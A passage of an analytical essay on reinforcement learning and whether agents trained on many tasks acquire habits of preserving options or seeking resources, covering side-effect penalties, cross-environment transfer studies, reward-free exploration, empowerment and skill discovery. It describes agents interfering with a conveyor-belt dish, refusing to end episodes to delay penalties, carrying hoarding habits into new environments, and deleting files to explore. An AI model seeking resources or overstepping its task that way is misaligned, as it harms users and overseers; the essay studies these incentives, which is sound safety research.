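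To see how the correction affects actions that preserve options, we can add a slope to the fork, so that an agent that does nothing slides left to D. If each end state is equally likely to be the next goal, and we leave out discounting and β, the uncorrected auxiliary reward is 3/4 after going right and 1/4 after going left, so the agent resists the slope. With the correction, the agent is rewarded for keeping an option open only if inaction would also have left it open. The reference agent slid to D and can't reach A, B or C, so those states no longer count, and the auxiliary reward becomes 0 after going right and 1/4 after going left.

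### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested these rewards in gridworlds, small simulated floors on which the agent moves one square at a time or stays put.

- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent can walk straight to its goal or take a longer path and push the dish off the belt.
- In Vase, the shortest path runs through a vase, and a longer one goes around it.
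- In Box, the agent has to move a box out of its way. The quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable.
- In Soko-coin, the agent collects coins that lie behind two or three boxes. It gets to them faster if it pushes the boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them.

The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode at the end of training. The exact agents compute the value of future tasks directly, while the approximate ones estimate it with a small neural network. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes.

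| Reward added to the task reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

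The reversibility reward prevented the damage in Vase but not in Box or Soko-coin, where the task requires an irreversible step. The exact future-task reward prevented all the side effects but made the agent take the sushi in every episode. Adding the baseline stopped this without bringing back the side effects. The approximate version was less reliable, and the agent still caused about one side effect per episode with three boxes.

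The first row of the table, for agents that got only the task reward, matters as much to the argument from many tasks as the other rows. These agents caused every side effect in the table and never touched the sushi. Agents avoided side effects or interfered with the sushi only when Krakovna and colleagues added the value of later tasks to the reward. The environments are tiny and were designed to separate these two behaviours, so the results show that such an incentive can arise but not how strong it would be in a realistic setting.

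### Choosing what to compare with

The correction needs a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose one, and doing nothing isn't always an available action. They also had to decide when to start the comparison. Suppose the agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If we compare each action with doing nothing from the previous moment on, the broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore start the baseline at the beginning of the episode, when the door is still shut.

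With this approach, an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back, because by default the vase would have fallen off the end and broken. A suggested fix is to reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, which removes the reason to put it back.

Randomness creates another difficulty. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone on that visit and avoid breaking the vase on the other nine. It would have to compare its actions with what the visitor was going to do on each visit. A simulator can replay the same random events, but it is unclear how to make this comparison outside one.

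Another approach is to include what other agents will be able to achieve in the agent's reward. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) train an agent in a simulated workshop that has only one key. In one version, two agents work at the same time, and the trained agent's reward includes the other's reward multiplied by a weight. Returning the key lowers the trained agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's total from −123 to −33. As with the vase, returning it is therefore worthwhile if the weight is above 1/90, or about 0.011, and the optimal behaviour changed at this weight. Letting the other agent use the key first lowers the trained agent's own reward by a further 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the weight is above 1.

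In another version, the others act only after the trained agent has finished, and the agent receives a reward based on their expected return when its episode ends. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that this can give the agent an incentive never to finish, because if the others' expected return is negative, the agent can delay or avoid the penalty by continuing. They prove that an optimal agent will still finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to end the episode from any state.

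## Checking whether resources and habits carry over between environments

Three things might carry over from one training environment to another, and each needs its own check.

- **The resource itself.** Money, a password or a backup from one task might still exist in the next. A reset normally removes it, and even without a reset, it has to be of some use in the next environment.
- **The habit of acquiring it.** This lives in the network's weights, which a reset leaves alone. An agent might go on collecting discount codes in every shop it visits.
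- **A general concept of a resource.** An agent with such a concept could enter an environment unlike any in its training, work out what plays the part of money or access there, and get hold of it.

Suppose the trainer adds a harbour environment alongside the fork, where the left channel leads to three berths and the right channel to one. An agent with the habit of turning right will do so here too and end up with fewer options, while an agent with a general concept of open options will go left. The argument from many tasks depends on either the habit or the concept carrying over between environments, since the resource itself rarely does.

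The payoff of keeping options open can survive if a trainer joins environments within one episode. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that wraps existing environments, including a component that chains two of them together. In its example, an agent must put a clean mug on a desk and then heat a potato in the same house, and succeeds only if it does both. What the agent learned about the kitchen in the first half can help in the second, but it would not help if the second half were a web shop. The method improved results by up to 9.0 points, but the test used new tasks from the same benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar environments.

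### Which resources the environments share

The table compares five kinds of environment. Its entries are judgements about typical versions, so a particular environment may differ. "Capped" means there is a limit the agent can't raise.

| Environment | Information | Time or tokens | Money | Access rights | Saved copies of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | Mostly given in the question | Helps, capped | None | None | None needed |
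| Code repository | Can acquire, helps | Helps, capped | None | Usually fixed at the start | Can acquire, helps after a bad edit |
| Web shop | Can acquire, helps | Helps, capped | Capped by a price limit, and leftover money rarely helps | Usually fixed at the start | None |
| Household simulator | Can acquire, helps | Helps, capped | None | Usually none | None |
| Business simulation | Can acquire, helps | Helps, capped | Can acquire, helps, and may be the score itself | Can sometimes acquire, may help | Can sometimes acquire, may help |

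Information is the only resource that the agent can usefully acquire in four of the five environments. More time or tokens would help in all five, but the agent can only conserve them. Money is worth accumulating in one. If these environments came up equally often, training would tend to reinforce gathering information before acting much more broadly than seeking money or access. Tarsney lists information among the candidates for a convergent goal, but a habit of reading more files is very different from seeking power.

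Gathering information also takes time. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, allow agents 10 turns in a web shop and 30 in a household simulator during training. Training a small model on easy tasks in a simulated grid world reinforced finishing quickly. Its average episode fell from 10.76 turns to 4.19, and from about 625 tokens to 161. They also used another model to classify the trained agents' failures. On question-answering tasks with a search engine, it classified more than a fifth of the failures as guessing or making things up when the agent should have used its tools. So even when a resource is useful in most environments, agents may not form a reliable habit of using it.

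### A habit that pays in three environments out of ten

Suppose an action, such as making a backup, gains 0.2 in 30 per cent of environments and costs 0.05 in the rest. An agent that always takes it changes its average return by

0.3 · 0.2 − 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.06 − 0.035 = 0.025

Training on the average therefore reinforces the habit of taking the action in every environment, even though the action lowers the return in most of them. With these gains and losses, training would reinforce the habit whenever the action helps in more than 20 per cent of environments.

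A policy that recognises its environment can take the action only where it pays, which brings 0.06 on average. Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If the policy classifies its environment correctly with probability q, it gains

0.3 · q · 0.2 − 0.7 · (1 − q) · 0.05 = 0.095q − 0.035

which is more than 0.025 if q is above about 0.63. A language-model agent can usually tell a shop from a code repository by the names of its tools, so the confined habit should be within its reach. Whether gradient descent finds it depends partly on how far the network's shared parameters spread a habit from one environment to the next.

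A policy might confine a habit to certain environments because it has learned which training environments reward the action, or because it can infer where the action would help. Both kinds of policy earn 0.06 in training, and they differ only in environments that the agent hasn't seen.

| What the policy has learned | Average gain in training | New environment where the action helps | New environment where it costs |
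|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the action | 0.025 | Takes it | Takes it |
| Take it only in the training environments where it paid | 0.06 | Doesn't take it | Doesn't take it |
| Take it wherever it would help | 0.06 | Takes it | Doesn't take it |

Real policies are unlikely to fit one row exactly. An agent that has learned a list of environments may respond to a new one by doing whatever it did in the most similar one on the list. But a high training score doesn't determine how an agent will treat resources elsewhere. The second and third policies in the table have the same score, yet only the third would seek out an unfamiliar resource.

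### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of transfer between agent environments. They trained two Qwen2.5 language models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop. In SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft it gathers materials and crafts items, as in Minecraft. ALFWorld is a household simulator, and BabyAI is the grid world mentioned above. The table gives changes from the untrained model, in points out of 100.

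| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, average of the other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

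In unseen environments, the smaller model gained 3.32 points on average and the larger model gained 3.44. The larger model's gain was about a twelfth of its average gain in the environment it trained on.

Transfer was greater where two environments required the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's score in WebShop from 28.59 to 47.07. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the important details. This habit of acquiring information carried over to another environment with a search bar. A model trained in the household simulator did not learn this habit, and when its first search failed on SearchQA, it kept repeating nearly the same query.

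TextCraft looks closest to practice in gathering resources, since its actions are getting materials, crafting and checking the inventory. Training on it improved the larger model's scores in other environments and slightly lowered the smaller model's. But models gather materials in TextCraft to make a requested item, and the scores don't measure whether either model collected more than it needed in other environments.

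A habit learned in BabyAI apparently carried over and did harm. After training there, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. They say the model came to rely on the list and then had trouble producing valid actions in environments without one. This explanation is plausible, but the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so the effect must also depend on something else.

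The results of training the larger model in two environments in turn are especially relevant to the worked case. A model trained in WebShop and then BabyAI scored 86.38 in WebShop, almost unchanged from 86.50. A model trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI fell from 38.30 to 23.00 in WebShop, where it had never trained. We would expect this if a policy keeps a habit in check in environments it knows and falls back on it in unfamiliar ones. A developer who checked only the training environments could easily miss such a habit.

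### Which kinds of variety help

Transfer can also be negative overall. In preliminary experiments, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, with three random seeds per run. They rate Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, as the best preparation for other environments. They rate ALFWorld as the worst, although it is more realistic than Sokoban.

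Sokoban resembles the fork, because a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to how much information the agent has to process and how hard the task is to plan, rather than to learning to avoid dead ends. They tested the first factor by adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent observes. This improved transfer without adding any irreversible choices, so irreversibility isn't necessary for the effect. Learning to avoid dead ends might still contribute, but four environments that differ in many ways are too few to tell.

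Another approach is to keep the tasks the same and change the harness, which is the software between the model and the environment. The harness includes the instructions, the tools, what the agent observes, how it keeps track of earlier steps and the procedure it follows. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) created three versions of each of these five parts, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained models on 18 combinations, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts came up equally often, and tested on 18 others.

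Training on the 18 combinations raised average scores on the unseen combinations by 3.57 to 9.80 points over training on a single harness, depending on the model and the training algorithm. In one comparison, the model trained on the 18 scored 0.19 points lower than the single-harness model on the harness that model had trained on, and 10.48 points higher on unseen ones. Training on all 243 combinations with the same budget did worse than training on the 18, even though the 243 included those in the test.

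Some of these versions replace the names of tools with meaningless identifiers. If we did this at the fork, "left" and "right" might become "x7" and "q2" in one episode and something else in the next. An agent that learned to choose the word "right" would fail, while one that learned to head for the junction could adapt. Varying the harness can make a habit less dependent on wording, but the agent doesn't encounter any new kind of resource, because the tasks and the world behind the tools stay the same.

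Zhang and colleagues, who want to vary the rules as well, propose training for the average return over environments, including how well the agent does after some steps of adapting to each one. If they are right, this variety would favour agents that work out what is useful in an unfamiliar place, which would bring those agents closer to a general concept of a resource. Their position paper doesn't test this claim. They agree that more goals within one environment may be enough if the agent will always work under the same rules. They also discuss the objection that agents may overfit to the quirks of synthetic environments.

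By their definition, a change to the available tools is enough to make a new environment, so their position is supported, for changes of interface, by the experiments of Bai and colleagues. Those experiments don't show whether new dynamics, such as different prices or different ways to lose money, would have a similar effect.

### Changes in what agents do, prefer and know

Most of this evidence consists of scores. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) also counted what a model did. At the company Surge AI, they trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing, but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent.

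They compared the model's behaviour before and after training on 731 of those software problems. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of the code rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent. The model got no direct reward for running tests, so this is a good candidate for a habit that carried over. Tests also give the agent information about its own work, but the trained model didn't gather more information generally. It made 23.9 lookup calls per attempt, compared with 25.6 before, and less of what it retrieved was repetition (14.3 per cent, down from 22.5).

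Even the increase in testing is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning alone. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up the habit of testing by imitation. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once and did not try to separate the effects of the two stages. They also guaranteed low-scoring attempts a small minimum reward that grew with the number of tool calls and the variety of tools. Such a reward can teach a model to use tools even when a task doesn't call for them.

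Preferences can carry over too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one goal and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never trained on. The agents chose fairly consistently, and by giving each object a single score, Brown and Young could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had set aside for testing.

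In the maze experiment, agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. A feature that both goals shared became more attractive, and the agent learned to value the second goal's other feature less than it otherwise would have. If resources worked the same way, an agent that found money useful in successive stages of training might come to value money itself. But the agents were rewarded directly for the shapes in the mazes, whereas money is usually a means to something else. The experiment doesn't show that an agent comes to value means in this way.

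To have a general concept of a resource, an agent would also need to know how unfamiliar environments work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Reinforcement learning on computer terminals alone raised the model's terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose for software engineering (by 11.5 points), web search (11.8) and other tools (5.0). Knowledge such as how errors spread from one step to the next may therefore transfer more readily than the skills that Xi and colleagues measured, though the two sets of scores aren't comparable. These scores measure only prediction, and an agent could predict what money would buy without trying to get any.

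How well knowledge and skills transfer between environments may depend on the text the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer between mathematics, code and science, which are common in that text, and very little for abstract logic, which is rarer.

### Skill at tasks and the pursuit of resources

These studies measure whether task skill transfers, but none measures whether an agent that learned to secure money, access or backups in some environments also secures them in others. Either can transfer without the other. An agent can score higher in a new shop because it writes better search queries, without acquiring anything it would not have acquired before. It can also carry over a habit of hoarding that leaves its score unchanged or lowers it, as relying on listed actions apparently lowered scores in WebShop.

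The average gain of 3.44 points in unseen environments does not measure how far resource-seeking spreads, so its small size is no reason to think the spread is limited. The studies make it plausible that an agent rewarded for acquiring resources in one environment could keep doing so in another, especially a similar one. They do not establish how often that happens, or whether agents form anything as general as a concept of a resource.

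Benchmark scores would be a poor way to check whether a habit carries over between environments. Suppose an agent carries the backup habit into a new benchmark of 200 tasks, where making a backup in every task lowers its score by 5 percentage points. With one attempt per task and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is also about 5 points, so we could easily mistake the drop for chance. If we counted backups instead, we would see them rise from almost none to one in every task.

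## Preparing an agent for tasks that are not yet known

The argument from many tasks treats a training mix as a broad sample of reward functions, which is at best roughly true of real mixes. Some training methods make this assumption on purpose because their designers don't yet know what they will want from the agent. They train it with no task reward and try to make it ready for any reward function. Most of these methods make sure that the agent goes to D in the fork, whereas they should produce agents that avoid D if being ready for every task meant keeping options open.

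### Exploring before there is a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an unknown environment for a number of episodes without receiving any reward, and records the states it visits, the actions it takes and the states that follow. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function and has to compute a good policy from its records, without acting in the environment again. The reward function may be chosen to make this as hard as possible. The records are good enough if, for every reward function, the resulting policy's expected return is within a small margin ε of the best possible. The paper studies how many episodes of exploration this takes.

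Developers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and ordinary reinforcement learning may need new data after each adjustment. This practical problem motivated Jin and colleagues' question.

Some states are so hard to reach that no explorer could learn much about them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their example, the best policy for reaching one state succeeds one time in a million, so with δ = 1/100,000 the explorer can ignore that state. This is safe because every reward is between 0 and 1, so a state the agent almost never reaches can add almost nothing to its average return. They set δ to ε/(2nH²), where n is the number of states and H the number of steps in an episode.

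Their algorithm has four steps.

1. For each state and each step of the episode, set an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. Run a standard learning algorithm on this reward and keep the policies it tries.
2. Draw policies at random from the whole collection, run them and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state.
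4. When a reward function arrives, compute a good policy for the estimated environment.

At the fork, the first step trains some policies to reach A, B or C and others to reach D. If we keep only an equal number of policies for each of these four end states, about a quarter of the exploration episodes go left.

Later algorithms choose more directly where to explore. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that keeps an upper bound on how wrong the agent's estimates could be for any policy and any reward function. The agent goes wherever this bound is largest, and it stops when the bound at the starting state falls below ε/2. If the agent had gone right at the fork ten times and never gone left, the bound for going left would still be at its maximum.

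Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, describe an ideal exploring policy, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of taking each action in each state. The fork has five such probabilities, two for the first move and three for the choice at the junction. If the agent goes left with probability p and chooses evenly among A, B and C, the sum is

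log p + log(1 − p) + 3 · log((1 − p)/3)

which is highest at p = 1/5. An explorer that always goes right has p = 0 and a score of minus infinity, so by this standard the policy that keeps most options open is as bad as a policy can be.

### What readiness for any reward costs

For an environment with n states and m actions, Jin and colleagues prove that on the order of n²mH⁵/ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, and that any algorithm needs at least on the order of n²mH²/ε². These expressions leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the number of episodes grows, but we can't use them to calculate an actual number.

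The factor nm appears because the agent may have to try each action in each state. The factor 1/ε² is typical of sampling, where halving the error takes four times as much data. The powers of H appear because longer episodes have larger returns and more steps over which errors can build up.

The second factor of n arises because the agent doesn't know the reward while exploring. An agent that knows the value of each next state only has to estimate the average value of what follows an action, but one that may be given any reward function later has to estimate the probability of every possible next state. Jin and colleagues show this with a start state from which each action leads to any of many end states with nearly equal probability. A later reward function can favor almost any group of those end states, so the agent has to learn all the small differences between actions. Doubling the number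 of states therefore quadruples the exploration needed, rather than doubling it as it would with a known reward.

| What the agent must be ready for | Leading term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward (enough episodes) | n²mH⁵/ε² | Jin and colleagues |
| Any reward (enough episodes) | n²mH⁴/ε² | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Any reward (no algorithm needs less) | n²mH³/ε² | Ridel and Cohen |
| A reward from a small class known in advance (enough episodes) | nmH³/ε² | Ridel and Cohen |

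The lower bound in the third row applies when the environment's rules may change from one step of the episode to the next. An algorithm by Ménard and colleagues already matched this bound up to logarithmic factors, so the amount of data needed in such environments is known to that precision. With episodes of 20 steps, going from H⁵ to H³ reduces the data needed by a factor of 400.

The last row is closest to the situation of a developer with a fixed list of training tasks. If the later reward must come from a list of moderate size, the second factor of n disappears. Preparing for a large but known set of tasks therefore takes much less exploration than preparing for every task, even when the agent sees no rewards while exploring.

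None of these figures helps when the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) replace the list of states with d numerical features. If both the environment's transitions and the later rewards are linear in these features, about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough, however many states there are. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduce this to d²H⁵/ε² and prove that even an agent that knows its reward needs on the order of d²H²/ε². Both bounds grow with d², so not knowing the reward does not worsen the dependence on the number of features.

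This result is good partly because the agent is prepared only for rewards that are weighted sums of the given features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) allows arbitrary rewards after about d²H⁵/ε² episodes of exploration, but it requires the transitions to be a weighted mixture of d known patterns. Each of these results depends on the designer knowing something substantial in advance about the rewards, the environment or both.

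### Empowerment

Readiness can also be a property of where the agent is, in addition to what it has recorded. *Empowerment* (2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from its actions to what its sensors pick up later. Imagine that the agent is sending a message to an observer who can't see its actions, only where it ends up. Empowerment is the largest number of bits it can get across on average:

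empowerment(s) = max I(actions; later state)

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about the actions from seeing the later state. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. If the environment is deterministic, this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable end states, the form used in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026).

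At the junction, empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. At D it is 0 because every action leads to the same place, a case that *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) mentions. At the start, looking two moves ahead, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares such capacities with the entropy of the goal, which is log₂ N for N equally likely goals. The fork has four tasks, so the goal has 2 bits of entropy. The start has exactly enough empowerment to serve every task, while the junction falls 0.42 bits short because it can't serve the task at D.

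Empowerment and POWER, the average best attainable reward, can still respond very differently to the same change. Suppose the doors at the junction are unreliable, so the agent reaches its chosen end state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. Its empowerment falls by more than half, from 1.58 bits to 0.66, while its average reward over the even mix of tasks falls by a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.6. The unreliable doors make it harder for an observer to infer the agent's choice from where it ends up, but the agent still usually reaches the end state it wants.

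Counting outcomes also brings back the difficulty with Dreamland. If D contains ten separate rooms, going left leads to log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of empowerment, and an agent that seeks empowerment should prefer it. *Prediction and Empowerment* proves that an agent's influence over what it observes can't exceed its influence over the state of the world, and is smaller if its sensors miss relevant differences. This suggests one limit to the problem. If the agent's sensors can't tell the ten rooms apart, the rooms add nothing to its empowerment over observations, but someone still has to decide which differences the sensors should detect.

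*Empowerment* points out that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow the random choice of actions that achieves the capacity. At the start of the fork, achieving full capacity requires the agent to reach all four end states equally often, so a quarter of its trips go to D. An agent that moves to whichever neighbouring state has more empowerment goes right every time, away from D. It would stay at the junction if it could, because its empowerment drops to zero as soon as it enters A, B or C.

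### Skills learned without a reward

Unsupervised skill discovery puts the first of these behaviours to use. A skill is a policy with a label z, and one network can hold many skills if it takes the label as an input. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a 2018 method that trains a second network to guess the label from the states the agent visits, and rewards a skill for being easy to recognise. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the objective behind such methods, which is to maximise

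I(state; z) = average of [log ρ(state | z) − log ρ(state)]

Here ρ(state | z) is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that skill z spends in a state, and ρ(state) is the same share averaged over all skills. The objective is large when each skill takes the agent to states that the other skills rarely visit.

At the fork this gives four skills, one for each end state. With γ = 0.9, the best distribution over skills gives the skill for D a probability of about 27 per cent. This is slightly more than a quarter because the skills for A, B and C all pass through the junction, which makes them a little harder to tell apart. The objective therefore slightly favours the dead end instead of teaching the agent to avoid it.

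Eysenbach and colleagues treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. For any reward function that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some such reward function. They prove that the learned skills always lie at corners, so no skill is useless. But under a mild condition there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and two actions, there could be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners but at most ten distinct skills.

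The objective can leave out a policy that a later task needs. For example, suppose each of three buttons sends a robot to one of three rooms with these probabilities.

| Button | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Mutual information is highest when the robot uses the first two buttons equally often and never uses the third, because the third button's results are too similar to a mixture of the other two's. If a later task gives a reward of 1 in Room 3, the third button yields an average reward of 0.2, while each learned skill yields 0.1. Making the label longer wouldn't help, since a third skill wouldn't increase the objective.

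The skills do better as a starting point for further learning. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine an adversary who picks the reward function after seeing how the agent initially divides its time between states. The agent then adapts, and is scored on the sum of its remaining regret (how much less it earns than the best policy) and the distance it has moved from its initial distribution. Starting from the average distribution of the learned skills minimises the worst total the adversary can force. The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its time in each state directly, without having to learn which actions would do so. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model somewhat unrealistic, and real learning algorithms have no such ability.

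A second weakness is that skills can be recognisable without being very different. A robot could satisfy the objective by standing in slightly different spots. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) distinguishes methods based on mutual information from newer ones that reward distance between the states that different skills reach. METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures this distance by the number of steps between states. By that measure, A, B and C are worth more than D in the fork because they are two steps away and D is only one. A longer corridor on the left would make D worth more, even though it would still be a dead end.

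### A policy for each new reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy as soon as a reward function is given, without further training. It builds on the discounted visit counts that Turner and colleagues use to describe options. An agent that can already predict these visits only has to weight them by the new rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) defines the successor measure as the expected discounted visits after a given state and first action.

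The number of policies is far too large for a network to store the visits under each one. Forward-backward representations, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, compress them into two sets of vectors. One network gives each state x a "backward" vector b(x), and the other gives a "forward" vector f(s, a, w) for taking action a in state s and then following the policy for task w. Training makes their product match the visits to x, relative to how common x is in the training data:

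visits to x ≈ f(s, a, w) · b(x)

When the agent receives a reward function R, it computes the task vector w, which is the average of R(x) · b(x) over the data. It then takes the action with the highest f(s, a, w) · w. If each end state of the fork has its own coordinate, a reward at A puts all the weight on A's coordinate, so the agent goes to A.

Training needs no rewards because it relies on consistency between the visits predicted at successive steps. The visits predicted after an action should equal the next state plus γ times the visits predicted from that state. Training adjusts the networks until this holds as closely as possible across the data and many values of w.

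Researchers often call agents of this kind behaviour foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them as producing near-optimal policies for "any given reward function". *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) makes the safer claim that they produce approximately optimal policies for "a broad family" of reward functions. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports scores for simulated bodies in a standard benchmark with a maximum score of 1,000. The table gives averages over four runs on three tasks. PSM and RLDP are alternatives to the forward-backward method, and the "untrained" agents use features from a network with random weights.

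| Task | Untrained features | Forward-backward | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 75 | 381 | 451 | 334 |
| Run backward | 60 | 142 | 159 | 171 |
| Walk backward | 273 | 630 | 818 | 822 |

Learned features clearly help, and no method is best at all three tasks. Scores differ more between tasks than between methods. RLDP scores 822 for walking backwards and 171 for running backwards, after a single round of pretraining meant to serve both. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the features, the policy or the data caused the difference. An agent that learns from stored data can't explore to fill gaps in that data. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which gives both networks a more expressive design, includes tests with only 100,000 recorded transitions, where such gaps should matter more.

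Developers can also favour some behaviours during pretraining. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a controller for a humanoid robot that can respond to many kinds of instruction, such as a movement to copy or a reward to maximise. The controller learns forward-backward representations by acting in a simulator without rewards, and uses recordings of movement to keep its behaviour close to natural movement. This is sensible for a humanoid, but it means the robot doesn't prepare equally for everything its body could do.

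### Why coverage leads into dead ends

To prepare for all four tasks, an explorer at the fork has to find out where left leads. In the standard setting this takes one episode, because a reset brings the agent back to the start. An explorer that avoided D to keep its options open would not learn a route to D, so it would be unprepared for the task that gives reward there. With resets, preparing for every task therefore requires a different move from preserving options.

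We can now remove the resets and add passages that lead back from A, B and C to the junction and from the junction to the start. D still has no exit, so the explorer should visit everything else before entering it. If the explorer still went left a quarter of the time, it would make only three trips to the right on average before getting stuck in D.

Whether the agent should enter D at all depends on where the next task begins. If it begins wherever the agent is, an agent that knows the map and is still at the start or the junction can reach all four end states and earn 1 on every task, while one that has entered D earns 1/4 on average. In this case, preparing for unknown tasks and preserving options both mean staying out of D until a task gives reward there.

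If the environment resets, the agent loses any good position it has reached, so it can prepare only by learning, including about dead ends. If the environment doesn't reset, how ready the agent is also depends on its position. A software agent that practises in a fresh container every time could prepare well by deleting important files to see what breaks, but that would be a terrible way to prepare on a user's computer.

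Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) study exploration without resets in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*. Their main guarantee requires that the agent can get from every state to every other state in finite expected time. The environment's diameter is the longest expected time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route. When the agent needs many samples, the total number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of samples times the diameter, ignoring logarithmic factors. The fork with a closed D has an infinite diameter, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

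The diameter also shows that permanence is a matter of degree, with a truly permanent mistake as the limiting case. If D had an exit that took 50 steps to use, returning from ten visits would take about 500 steps. The explorer would still need to go there, but it would have a reason to visit D late and to learn as much as possible each time.

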